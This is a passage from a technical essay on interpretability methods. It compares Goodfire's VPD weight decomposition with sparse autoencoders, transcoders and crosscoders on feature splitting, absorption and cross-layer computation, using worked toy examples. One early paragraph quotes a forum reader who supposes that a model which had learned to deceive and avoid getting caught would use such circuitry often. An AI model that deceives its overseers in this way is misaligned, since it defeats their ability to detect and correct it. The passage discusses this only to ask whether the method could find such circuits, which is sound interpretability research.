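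Others can at least use the released decomposition. Mayner loaded it for *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an experiment on Goodfire's own site, and checked that the model's outputs match the original when every part is on. Mayner then tested how best to group subcomponents into larger components. Grouping subcomponents that the model needs on the same tokens worked better than grouping them by gradients. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", turning on only the chosen groups restored 99.9 percent of the gap in the log-probability of "her" between the model with all groups off and with all groups on. This is encouraging for VPD, but the experiment did not include a transcoder.

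A reader of Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement on the forum LessWrong worried that VPD looks for parts that matter on only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth finding may be in use much of the time. The reader gave the example of the circuitry behind a deceptive character who is trying not to get caught, which might be used rarely in ordinary text but often in a model that had learned to deceive.

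One of the paper's authors replied that VPD can find parts that are nearly always on. It captured attention to the previous token with two subcomponents, which are needed on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens. But the author conceded that if a layer had many circuits all in use on every token, VPD would have trouble telling them apart. SPD had the same problem with the identity matrix in the toy model. If the circuits are used often but not always, and not always together, separating them would lower VPD's training loss, so in principle the method should do it. The author wasn't sure that the optimisation would manage this in practice.

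The objection applies at least as much to transcoders. If 16 latents are active per token, a latent that is always on takes up one of the 16 places on every token, so it is worth learning only if it reduces the loss more than other latents would in that place.

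## Does weight decomposition escape feature splitting?

Feature splitting means that the number of latents a researcher chooses for a dictionary changes what the dictionary finds. Bushnaq and colleagues claim that VPD is free of this problem "either in principle or in practice". Their argument from principle holds for some kinds of splitting but not others. In practice, the number of subcomponents VPD uses stays flat when it is allowed more, which is good evidence for their claim. A second test, which matches parts between runs, is weaker than it looks because VPD's parts don't match well between runs in the first place.

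### Why larger dictionaries split their latents

The best-known case of feature splitting, from Anthropic's 2023 work on sparse autoencoders, involves base64, which writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A small autoencoder had one latent for base64. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes how larger ones had separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64.

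The training loss rewards feature splitting. Suppose a model represents three punctuation marks and four languages, each with its own direction of length 1, all at right angles. The activation on a French comma is the comma direction plus the French direction. A dictionary with seven latents, one per direction, rebuilds every activation exactly with two latents active. A dictionary with 12 latents, one per combination (French comma, Polish comma and so on), does the same with only one active. The sum of the latents' strengths falls from 2 to 1.41, so the larger dictionary has a lower L1 penalty, but it has replaced the comma latent with four narrower ones.

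*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a similar example, in which one latent for punctuation breaks up into latents for commas, periods and question marks. No latent is then left for punctuation in general, even if the general category is what the model actually uses. (In absorption, the general latent survives but has gaps.)

Splitting can happen even when a dictionary hasn't captured any real structure in the data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a distribution on which 1,000 randomly constructed latents get a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best possible dictionary with two latents, presumably because a random dictionary that large has a latent close to almost any activation. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, a transcoder could memorise the dataset by having one latent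 per training example.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* argues that dictionary learning can't help splitting hierarchies, whatever the network does with them, so the base64 case doesn't imply that the network has no general representation of base64. Larger dictionaries aren't necessarily worse, either. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are features can reduce its error by merging features that tend to occur together, a fault that the survey calls *hedging*. Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary may be real features that the smaller one had merged.

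### The removal rule

In their 2025 paper on SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues argued for weight decomposition using the example of a layer that only multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. They argued that a transcoder for such a layer can keep improving its loss by adding latents, each for a narrower range of inputs. Extra weight components wouldn't help in the same way, because the components would no longer add up to the matrix.

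In VPD, requiring the subcomponents to sum to the original weights can't prevent feature splitting by itself, because the delta component Δ makes up any difference. The 2026 paper relies instead on VPD's removal rule, which requires the model to keep working with any mix of the unneeded subcomponents left on.

Take a layer that returns its input unchanged, so that its matrix is the 2×2 identity. Only three inputs ever occur, all of length 1 and lying at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

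- **x**₁ = (1, 0)
- **x**₂ = (0.5, 0.866)
- **x**₃ = (−0.5, 0.866)

A false decomposition gives each input its own part **xx**ᵀ, which reads and writes along the input's direction. On **x**₁, the first part reads 1 and writes (1, 0), which is correct. If the importance values mark only each input's own part as needed, the decomposition looks perfect because it uses one part per input and makes no error.

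But the other two parts also respond to **x**₁. The second reads 0.5 and writes 0.5 × (0.5, 0.866) = (0.25, 0.433). The third reads −0.5 and writes (0.25, −0.433). The three parts add up to 1.5 times the identity, so Δ is −0.5 times the identity.

| Switched on | Output for the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| First part only | (1, 0) |
| First and second | (1.25, 0.433) |
| First and third | (1.25, −0.433) |
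| All three | (1.5, 0) |
| All three and Δ | (1, 0) |
| First part and Δ | (0.5, 0) |

With all three parts on, the output is 1.5 times too large. With the first two on, it is too large and points 19 degrees away from the correct direction. VPD's random masks and its adversarial search would both expose these errors, but a test that always removed every unneeded part at once would miss them.

A correct decomposition exists, but it uses more parts across the three inputs. One part reads (1, −0.577) and writes **x**₁, and the other reads (0, 1.155) and writes **x**₂. They sum exactly to the identity. The second part reads 0 on **x**₁ and the first reads 0 on **x**₂, so each of these inputs needs only one part. The input **x**₃ needs both, which brings the total to four, compared with three for the false decomposition.

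No decomposition that satisfies the removal rule can have a total below four. If the total were three, each input would need exactly one part, and every other part would have to read 0 from it. Each part would then read 0 from two different directions in the plane, and therefore from every direction in the plane.

### The rule has a price

The false decomposition therefore uses a quarter fewer parts, which lowers its importance penalty, but its reconstruction losses are higher. With random masks on the unneeded parts and on Δ, the typical (root mean square) error on an input of length 1 is 0.25. The worst masks give an error of 0.5.

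Training favours the false decomposition only if the penalty on each active part is high enough. With squared error and random masks only, the threshold is about 0.19. With an equal mix of random and worst-case masks, as in VPD's weighting, it rises to 0.47. These thresholds are specific to the toy layer and are upper limits, because training could also find a compromise between the two decompositions. The adversarial loss raises the penalty at which splitting is favoured, but splitting remains possible with either set of masks.

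In the toy network with 50 neurons, SPD divided the output matrix into roughly 100 pieces instead of 50 when the importance penalty was too strong.

Bushnaq and colleagues later traced most of this splitting to masks that could go slightly below zero. In SPD, the function that turned the importance network's raw output into a lower limit for the mask had a slope of 0.01 below zero, so a raw output of −20 gave a lower limit of −0.2. A mask of −0.2 reverses a part and makes it subtract a little. In the three-input layer, letting masks range from −0.2 to 1 would lower their average from 0.5 to 0.4, so the unneeded parts would add less to the output. This may be why negative masks reduced the training penalty for false splits. VPD keeps every mask at zero or above, but during training it still passes back a small correction to subcomponents at zero so that they can become active again. Bushnaq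 and colleagues write that the spurious splitting "largely disappears" with this change, though they don't give a figure.

### Splits that the rule allows

The three-input example works because it has more inputs than dimensions. Without **x**₃, the correct decomposition above would give **x**₁ and **x**₂ one part each, and removing one input's part would never affect the other input. The rule would not penalize describing a layer that does the same thing to every input as two parts, one per input. In a 768-dimensional residual stream, up to 768 linearly independent inputs could each get their own part in this way.

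The same trick can split a mechanism that really is a single rank-one piece. Suppose a subcomponent reads the punctuation direction **p** and writes **u**. Commas arrive as **p** + **c** and full stops as **p** + **s**, where **p**, **c** and **s** have length 1 and are at right angles. Now replace the subcomponent with two:

- one that reads ½(**p** + **c** − **s**) and writes **u**
- one that reads ½(**p** − **c** + **s**) and writes **u**

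A component that acts on both commas and full stops can be split into two that add up to the original. The first reads 1 on a comma and 0 on a full stop, and the second does the reverse. On each token, removing the half that reads 0 doesn't change the output. Each token still needs one component, so the importance loss is the same as before the split. VPD's frequency loss is lower for the split version, because each half is needed on fewer tokens. That loss is meant to separate unrelated mechanisms, such as one for French and one for code, but it doesn't distinguish them from two halves of the same mechanism.

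A dictionary would have split punctuation for a different reason, but the researcher would end up with the same problem. Directions overlap in a real model, so the split would be less clean. The full-stop part would respond slightly to commas, and switching it on or off would reduce accuracy somewhat. The removal rule still gives VPD an advantage because it limits the splitting. A decomposition that obeys the rule eventually runs out of independent directions, while a dictionary can keep dividing a plane into narrower slices.

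### Counting the parts in use

Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD on their four-layer language model with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 subcomponents used in the main run. They counted how many were "alive", meaning active at least once per million tokens. For comparison, they used per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents.

VPD had between 6,500 and 7,000 alive subcomponents at every size, even as the number available increased eightfold, from about 19,500 to about 156,000. The number of subcomponents needed per token and the reconstruction quality also stayed about the same. By contrast, the transcoders used nearly all their latents at both sizes.

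The count of 6,500 to 7,000 is hard to reconcile with the roughly 10,000 subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues call alive in the main run. They call a subcomponent alive if its average importance is above one in a million. Since importance never exceeds 1, each of these subcomponents must be active more than once per million tokens, so the sweep should count it too. The sweep may cover only the MLP matrices, which transcoders replace, or it may require a higher importance to count a subcomponent as active. Neither would affect the comparison between sizes if the same rule applies to all four runs.

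Elsewhere in the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues advise against counting a subcomponent as used whenever it fires, because very small, meaningless firings are common and make it hard to choose a cut-off. They prefer average importance, which typically shows a sharp gap between used and unused subcomponents. A sweep using this measure would be more convincing.

The flat count is still the strongest evidence that VPD doesn't split the way dictionaries do. Bushnaq and colleagues also say they have seen the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy models and a two-layer model trained on simple stories, but they publish the sweep for only one language model.

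The sweep can't detect splits like the one for commas and full stops. Even its smallest run had nearly three times as many subcomponents as it used. If VPD had split some mechanisms as far as the removal rule permits, it could have done so equally in all four runs, and the number of subcomponents used would still be flat. The sweep does rule out splitting that continues as long as there are spare subcomponents.

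### Matching parts between dictionaries

A transcoder with eight times as many latents might use them all because it has found new features, so the growing count doesn't prove splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore checked how latents in the small and large dictionaries correspond. They counted two parts as a match if the cosine similarity of their output vectors was above 0.5 (vectors less than 60 degrees apart). For VPD, the output vector was the write vector of a subcomponent in an MLP layer's output matrix. A part with more than one match in the larger model has probably split.

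| Smaller model | Larger model | Parts with more than one match |
|---|---|---|
| PLT, 4,000 latents | PLT, 32,000 latents | 57.0% |
| VPD, half capacity | VPD, four times capacity | 2.7% |

The two members of each pair differ in size by a factor of eight. Bushnaq and colleagues found the results qualitatively stable for any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7.

The 57 percent figure is convincing evidence that transcoder latents split. Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, so chance can't produce that many double matches. The 2.7 percent figure for VPD has two possible explanations. A subcomponent might have exactly one counterpart in the larger run, meaning VPD found the same part again without splitting it, or it might have no counterpart.

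### Agreement between random seeds

Another experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They trained each method with five *seeds*, the numbers that set a training run's random starting values, and kept everything else the same. For each part in one run, they found the most similar part in another run, then averaged these best similarities. The transcoders had dictionaries of about 4,000 latents, with an average of 16 active.

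| Parts compared | Average best similarity between seeds |
|---|---|
| PLT, trained on each layer's output | 0.81 |
| CLT, trained on each layer's output | 0.61 |
| PLT, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| CLT, trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 |
| VPD subcomponents grouped into larger components | 0.32 |
| VPD whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 |
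| VPD write vectors before training | 0.13 |

For VPD's write vectors, the average best similarity is 0.48, which is below the matching test's threshold of 0.5. If a typical subcomponent has no match even in a run of the same size, it is unlikely to have two in a larger run. A low rate of multiple matches is therefore partly to be expected, whether or not VPD splits. Bushnaq and colleagues don't draw this connection, although they do describe the similarity between VPD runs of different sizes as low.

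This weakens the matching test but does not overturn it. The average could combine some subcomponents that match almost perfectly with others that hardly match at all. The seed comparison may also cover all 24 matrices, while the matching test used only the output matrices of the MLP layers. And the matching result reportedly held at a threshold of 0.3, well below VPD's average, so many subcomponents should have had at least one match at that threshold. The most useful missing number is the share of VPD subcomponents with exactly one match. If that share is high, the 2.7 percent is good evidence against splitting, but if it is low, the test provides little evidence about VPD.

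The row for whole subcomponents looks worse than it is because the cosine similarity between two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read vectors and their write vectors. Two subcomponents that score 0.5 on each vector therefore score only 0.25 as a whole, and a transcoder latent that scores 0.81 on each would score 0.66. The fairest comparison with the transcoders is between single vectors, where ordinary transcoders still agree much better than VPD.

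Much of this gap comes from what the methods are trained to match. An ordinary transcoder has to match all 768 numbers in each layer's output, which leaves it little freedom. VPD and the transcoders trained on the model's final output have to match only the predictions, which many different internal arrangements can do. Of the methods trained on the final output, VPD is slightly more consistent between seeds than the others. Ordinary transcoders are the most consistent overall, but they are also the ones that split. Consistency between seeds isn't evidence against splitting, because two runs can agree closely by learning the same narrow latents.

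### Is there one right set of parts?

Low agreement between seeds is a serious problem if a network has one correct set of parts, but if it has many, two runs can differ and both be correct.

The three-input layer has more than one best decomposition. The one above used **x**₁ and **x**₂ as its write vectors and needed two parts on **x**₃. Using **x**₂ and **x**₃ would be just as good, with two parts on **x**₁, and so would using **x**₁ and **x**₃. All three options are exact, obey the removal rule and use four parts over the three inputs. If the inputs are equally common, none of VPD's losses favors one decomposition over the others. Two runs that settled on different options would have an average best similarity of 0.75 between their write vectors, even though their decompositions were equally good.

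In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. Bart Bussmann and Lee Sharkey, who both co-wrote the paper, later worked on VPD.

Their first technique, *stitching*, moves latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some replace latents in the smaller autoencoder that behave similarly. Others are new and improve its performance when added, which shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. This fits the survey's warning about small dictionaries, and it means that a larger dictionary gains latents through both splitting and discovery.

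Leask and colleagues' second technique tests whether latents can be divided. They trained a *meta-SAE*, a sparse autoencoder whose inputs are the decoder vectors of another autoencoder. It broke the latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The Einstein latent came from a larger dictionary and is much like the French comma latent in the 12-latent example, since each stands for a combination of broader features.

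They concluded that researchers should either look for another way to find such units or choose the autoencoder size that suits the task. Parameter decomposition is one candidate, but nobody seems to have run either of their tests on it. Stitching would need some adapting, because adding a subcomponent from another run changes the sum, and Δ has to change to compensate.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim that VPD finds the unique answer. They write that agreement between seeds is desirable if all else is equal, but are unsure how much it should matter. Neural networks are *degenerate*, meaning that many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore think there could be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all faithful to the network's computation. They say the same of dictionaries, and think faithfulness is probably closer to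 what researchers want than agreement between seeds.

The toy models support part of this. On the networks that store features in superposition, where each feature has one obvious part, SPD's direction scores were 1.000 with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. On the networks that spread about 100 functions over two or three layers, Bushnaq and colleagues found that results varied with the seed, and suspected unlucky starting values. Poor optimisation and degeneracy (a real choice between equally good answers) could both produce a score of 0.48 on a language model. Comparing the five VPD runs could tell them apart. If all five reach the same loss and withstand the adversarial search equally well, the disagreement probably reflects degeneracy. If some are clearly better, the others haven't reached the best answer.

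VPD's list of parts also depends on settings the researcher chooses, though not on the number of available subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues report that when the frequency loss coefficient is too low, VPD tends to return fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. They recommend starting this coefficient at about half that of the importance loss and adjusting it if problems appear. The sweep varied only the number of available subcomponents, so it doesn't show how much the count of 6,500 to 7,000 would change if the frequency loss coefficient were doubled or halved.

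## Does weight decomposition escape feature absorption?

The design of weight decomposition probably doesn't prevent feature absorption. VPD's removal rule limits splitting, but in a simple case that one can check by hand, it permits absorption and VPD's sparsity penalties reward it. How often this happens in a real model is unknown. Researchers know much more about absorption in sparse autoencoders, and they have a training method that removes most of it.

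### The latent that skips "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption*. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's activation on the word. The probe for S gives a direction for "starts with S" that doesn't depend on any dictionary.

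In one Gemma Scope SAE, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 would have.

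Chanin and colleagues then turned off one latent at a time on the word "short". Turning off latent 1085, the "short" latent, hurt the model's spelling far more than turning off any other. After they removed the "starts with S" part of latent 1085, turning it off no longer had a significant effect, so the latent had been carrying the first-letter information.

The words that activate latent 6510 all start with S, so a researcher who looks at them has no reason to suspect that the latent fails to activate on other S words. Ordinary splitting is easier to notice. For example, one SAE in the same collection has separate latents for uppercase L and lowercase l, and a researcher who finds both can use them together.

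### Why sparsity rewards it

Let **p** be the direction for "starts with S" and **c** the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation on "snake" is **p**, and the activation on "short" is **p** + **c**. Two dictionaries can rebuild both exactly:

| | Intended dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | reads **p**, writes **p** | reads **p** − **c**, writes **p** |
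| Specific latent | reads **c**, writes **c** | reads **c**, writes **p** + **c** |
| Active on "snake" | general | general |
| Active on "short" | both | specific |

In the absorbed dictionary, the general latent's activation on "short" is 1 − 1 = 0, and the specific latent reconstructs the whole activation. Both dictionaries reconstruct without error, so any sparsity penalty, however small, makes the loss lower for the absorbed one. Chanin and colleagues also proved that every intermediate stage reconstructs both activations exactly. If the specific latent has absorbed a fraction δ of **p**, the two latents' strengths on "short" add up to 2 − δ, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss.

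They confirmed this with an SAE trained on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed that pair and still recovered the other two. The same happened in an SAE trained with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty, because absorption leaves room for another latent to be active.

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, the general latent fired on the combined input at only 0.22 when the feature's true strength was 1, and not at all when it was 0.75. In another test, where the specific feature appeared without the general one 5 percent of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 on the combined input instead of 1.

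### How common is it?

Chanin and colleagues computed an *absorption rate* over the words that the probe classified correctly. They counted a word as absorbed if none of the SAE's main latents for its letter were active and one other latent, whose direction aligned at least slightly with the probe's, clearly had the largest effect on the model's spelling.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones and some trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it, but no size or sparsity eliminated it.

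The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also can't be measured after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. By then, attention has moved the letter information to the token where the model answers, so turning off latents on the original word has little effect.

### Remedies for dictionaries

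In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) changed the training loss so that absorption increases it. Their dictionary has 65,536 latents, but the first 2,048, the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720 must each also reconstruct the activation without the later latents.

Suppose the smallest group contains the general latent from the table but not the specific one. On "short", an intact general latent writes **p** and leaves the error **c**, whose squared length is 1. An absorbed general latent writes nothing and leaves the error **p** + **c**, whose squared length is 2. The small group therefore has a lower squared error if its general latent is intact.

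Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAEs with existing types on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used the same training data in the same order for all of them. At an average of 40 active latents:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50 percent longer. Reconstruction was slightly worse, but when more latents were active, the model's predictions were about as good as with the other SAEs. These results come from the method's inventors, who measured absorption only for first letters, but a favourable choice of settings alone can't explain a tenfold drop in absorption.

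Absorption also occurred in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent for that name fired instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for "Lily" and a general female-word latent that still fired on the name.

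Lowering the sparsity penalty would not have the same effect, since absorption in the table does not reduce accuracy. It would help against a different fault, which Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also call absorption in *HiPACE*. In this fault, related concepts such as apple, banana and pear collapse into one shared latent for fruit. When *k* of these concepts are present at once, separate latents incur a total penalty of *k*λ, where λ is the penalty for each active latent. A shared latent incurs only λ but loses what distinguishes the concepts, which adds an error of *k*α², where α is the size of each concept's distinctive part. The shared latent therefore has the lower total loss when λ is above α²*k*/(*k* − 1). For two concepts with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. On synthetic data, Zhang and colleagues found that the switch to a shared latent occurred within 15 percent of the predicted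 threshold in all 30 settings they tried.

### The same trick with weights

The following example is a hand calculation and not a published result. Suppose a weight matrix receives only the activations **p** and **p** + **c** from before. It responds to **p** by writing **u**₁ and to **c** by writing **u**₂, so that

W = **u**₁**p**ᵀ + **u**₂**c**ᵀ

The obvious decomposition has one subcomponent for each term. But the matrix also splits exactly into these two:

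- A general part that reads **p** − **c** and writes **u**₁
- A specific part that reads **c** and writes **u**₁ + **u**₂

The parts sum to W because the two **u**₁**c**ᵀ terms cancel, so the delta component is zero. The outputs are also correct on both inputs. On "snake", the general part reads 1 and writes **u**₁, and the specific part reads 0. On "short", the general part reads 0, and the specific part reads 1 and writes **u**₁ + **u**₂.

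These are the read vectors of the absorbed dictionary, and if W returns its input unchanged, the write vectors are the same too. This decomposition satisfies the removal rule. Whichever part is idle reads exactly 0, so VPD can remove it or scale it by any amount without changing the output, even if an adversarial search chooses the amount.

Both of VPD's penalties are then lower for the absorbed pair. Suppose a batch of 1,000 tokens has 300 S words other than "short" and 100 instances of "short". The obvious pair needs its general part on 400 tokens and its specific part on 100, for a total of 500. The absorbed pair needs them on 300 and 100, for a total of 400. The frequency loss also falls, from about 4,120 to 3,140 before averaging. Unlike absorption, the comma and full stop split in the previous section left the importance loss unchanged.

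The removal rule doesn't prevent absorption, but it does exclude a cruder version in which the general part still reads **p**. That part would read 1 on "short", and leaving it on would write **u**₁ a second time. VPD therefore has to build the exception into the read vector, whereas a decomposition without the rule could leave the exception to the importance network.

The matrix does the same thing with **p** on both words, but the absorbed pair attributes this to two different parts. The pair is arguably still a fair description, since it is exact and uses fewer parts. The split matters for editing, though, because deleting the general part to stop the model from using "starts with S" removes the signal from "snake" but leaves all of it in "short".

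### Where the example stops working

The cancellation depends on **p** and **c** having equal strength on "short". If **p** has strength 1 and **c** has strength 0.5, the general part reads 0.5, and VPD needs both parts. The absorbed pair is then neither better nor worse than the obvious one. Small differences in strength matter less. With strengths of 1.1 and 1, the general part reads only 0.1, and training could still leave it out if the lower penalty outweighs the small error.

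The incentive for absorption is also weaker if the specific feature sometimes occurs without the general one. On **c** alone, the obvious pair needs one part, but the absorbed pair needs both, because the specific part writes an unwanted **u**₁ and the general part, which reads −1, has to cancel it. At equal strengths, the penalties favour absorption only if **p** + **c** is more common than **c** alone. This condition is easy to meet, and "short" meets it because it always begins with S. An SAE handles such exceptions less well because its ReLU prevents the general latent from having a negative strength and cancelling the unwanted output.

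Superposition works against absorption. If all directions have length 1, each part of the absorbed pair is about 1.41 times as large as its counterpart. When other features overlap with these directions, an idle part receives small stray inputs, and leaving it on produces about twice the squared error that its counterpart would. This would raise VPD's reconstruction losses for the absorbed pair, perhaps by enough to outweigh the benefit of absorption.

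Neurons after the matrix can also remove the saving. Suppose **u**₁ adds 1 to one neuron, while **u**₂ subtracts 2 from it and adds 1 to another. On "short", the first neuron receives −1 with the general part and −2 without it, and outputs 0 either way, so even the obvious pair needs only its specific part. The exception for "short" is in the model itself, so it is correct to describe the general part as unneeded there.

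### Measuring it in a trained decomposition

No absorption rate for VPD seems to be available to compare with the 0.49 and 0.05 above. Bushnaq and colleagues' tests for splitting are a poor substitute. Their count of subcomponents in use can't detect absorption, because it is two for both the obvious pair and the absorbed pair.

The matching test might catch the example above. If **u**₁ and **u**₂ are at right angles and equally long, the two write vectors of the absorbed pair have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Each part would then match both members of the same pair in a larger run, and the test would count this as splitting. But latent 1085 had a similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, so the test would probably miss absorption like that, because its threshold is 0.5.

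A small first experiment would train VPD on a single matrix with Chanin and colleagues' four artificial features as inputs. Researchers could vary how often the specific feature occurs alone and how much the feature strengths vary, then check whether training produces the absorbed pair. Gradient descent might not reach that pair even where it has a lower loss.

To measure how often absorption occurs in a language model, researchers would have to repeat the first-letter test on a weight decomposition. They would train probes on the activations entering a matrix and find the subcomponents whose causal importance best predicts each letter. They would then collect the words that the probes classify correctly but for which those subcomponents aren't needed. To check whether another subcomponent supplies the letter information for these words, they would remove only that part of its output and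 measure the effect on the model's spelling. This step separates absorption from real exceptions, such as the one in the neuron example.

The test should also count partial absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has a suitable measure, the share of the probe's signal that comes from other latents when the main ones supply too little. The paper also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, which would help because the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed may not spell well. Female names would be a good choice, because the model predicts gendered pronouns. If a subcomponent for female words is needed on "girl" and "Sue" but not on "Lily", and a subcomponent for "Lily" supplies the missing signal, VPD shows feature absorption. Transcoders trained on the same model would provide a baseline.

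If the absorption rate turns out to be high, VPD might reduce it by adapting the Matryoshka method. A small first group of subcomponents would have to reproduce the model's output as well as possible without the rest. In the example, a general part that skips "short" would then raise the loss, as it does in a nested dictionary.

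## How does each method represent a computation spread across layers?

A per-layer transcoder covers one MLP layer, and a VPD subcomponent covers one weight matrix. But a feature often stays in a language model's residual stream for many layers, and several layers can jointly compute it. A list of single-layer parts therefore contains many near-copies of the same feature and many fragments of the same computation.

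Dictionary methods represent a computation spread across layers by letting one latent write to several layers. APD learns components that each span every weight in the network. VPD learns pieces of single weight matrices and groups them afterwards, and the grouping is the least developed part of the method.

### Why features and computations span layers

Whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer changes it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, describes how SAEs trained separately on each layer therefore duplicate features. Suppose features 1 and 2 are in the stream at five consecutive layers, and MLP layers combine them into feature 3, which is present from the third layer on. Separate SAEs need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents for these three features. Most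 of the connections between those latents only link a feature at one layer to the same feature at the next.

A computation can also be split between layers. Two neighbouring MLP layers read almost the same residual stream and both add to it, so they work nearly in parallel. To add 1 along a direction, for example, one layer can add 0.6 and the next 0.4. A transcoder for either layer then finds a latent that performs only part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues think such splitting is natural when a model has more layers than the computation has steps.

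### Crosscoders

A crosscoder has one list of latents for several layers. The strength of latent *i* on a token is

fᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ¹·**a**¹ + **e**ᵢ²·**a**² + … + bᵢ)

where **a**¹, **a**² and so on are the activations at the different layers and **e**ᵢ¹, **e**ᵢ² are the latent's read vectors for them. Each latent also has one write vector per layer, **d**ᵢ¹, **d**ᵢ² and so on. The rebuilt activation at a layer is the sum of the write vectors for that layer, each multiplied by its latent's strength, plus a constant. Training minimises

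(squared error, summed over layers) + λ × (sum over latents of fᵢ × (‖**d**ᵢ¹‖ + ‖**d**ᵢ²‖ + …))

A crosscoder latent with strength 0.6 that writes vectors of length 1 and 2 at two layers has a penalty of 0.6 × (1 + 2) = 1.8, before multiplying by λ. Two separate SAE latents that wrote the same vectors would have the same total penalty, so sharing a latent between layers doesn't reduce the loss. Lindsey and colleagues chose this form partly so that they could compare a crosscoder's loss directly with that of separate SAEs. If the penalty instead treated all the write vectors as one long vector, whose length here is √5, or about 2.24, it would be 1.34, and a shared latent would have a lower penalty than two separate ones.

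In one experiment, a crosscoder trained on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. However, each crosscoder latent has vectors for all 18 layers, so training a crosscoder with 1,000 latents takes as much computation per step as training 18 SAEs with 1,000 latents each. In large training runs, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Its advantage is clearest when one counts active latents across the whole model, because a latent that writes at 18 layers then counts once.

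In a random sample of 50 crosscoder latents, most wrote most strongly at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually, and many still wrote substantially at most or all layers. Their write directions were much more similar from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they drifted, even between layers where the latent wrote strongly, so later layers do not simply leave features unchanged. A second crosscoder, trained on the activations before an MLP layer and on that layer's output, found many features in both places, but along directions that were only weakly related. An earlier method from Yun and colleagues used one fixed dictionary for all layers, so it would treat a feature that changes direction as several features.

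When a latent grows over several layers, those layers may be computing the feature together, or one layer may compute it and later layers amplify it. Lindsey and colleagues say that telling these cases apart would require analyzing the circuits.

The basic crosscoder isn't suited to analyzing how earlier layers affect later ones, because each latent reads all the layers. The activation at layer 10 helps determine how strong the latent is at layer 3, so one can't use the latent to explain how layer 3 affects layer 10. Lindsey and colleagues also trained a version in which each latent reads one layer and rebuilds that layer and all later ones. It needed three to four times as many latents to perform as well, but it made the order of causes and effects explicit.

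### Cross-layer transcoders

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies the same restriction to MLP layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trained CLTs on an 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent writes to the output of its own layer and all later ones, so the prediction for layer 5 is the sum of what the active latents in layers 1 to 5 write to it. The JumpReLU activation function sets a latent's strength to zero below a threshold and leaves it unchanged above.

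The training loss adds up the squared errors at all the MLP layers, plus a sparsity penalty

λ × (sum over latents of tanh(c × ‖**d**ᵢ‖ × aᵢ))

where aᵢ is the latent's strength, c is a constant and **d**ᵢ joins all its write vectors into one long vector. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active latents. Unlike the crosscoder's penalty, this one does favour sharing. With c = 1, three latents with strength 1 that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total penalty of 3 × tanh(1) = 2.28. One latent that makes all three writes has a penalty of tanh(√3) = 0.94.

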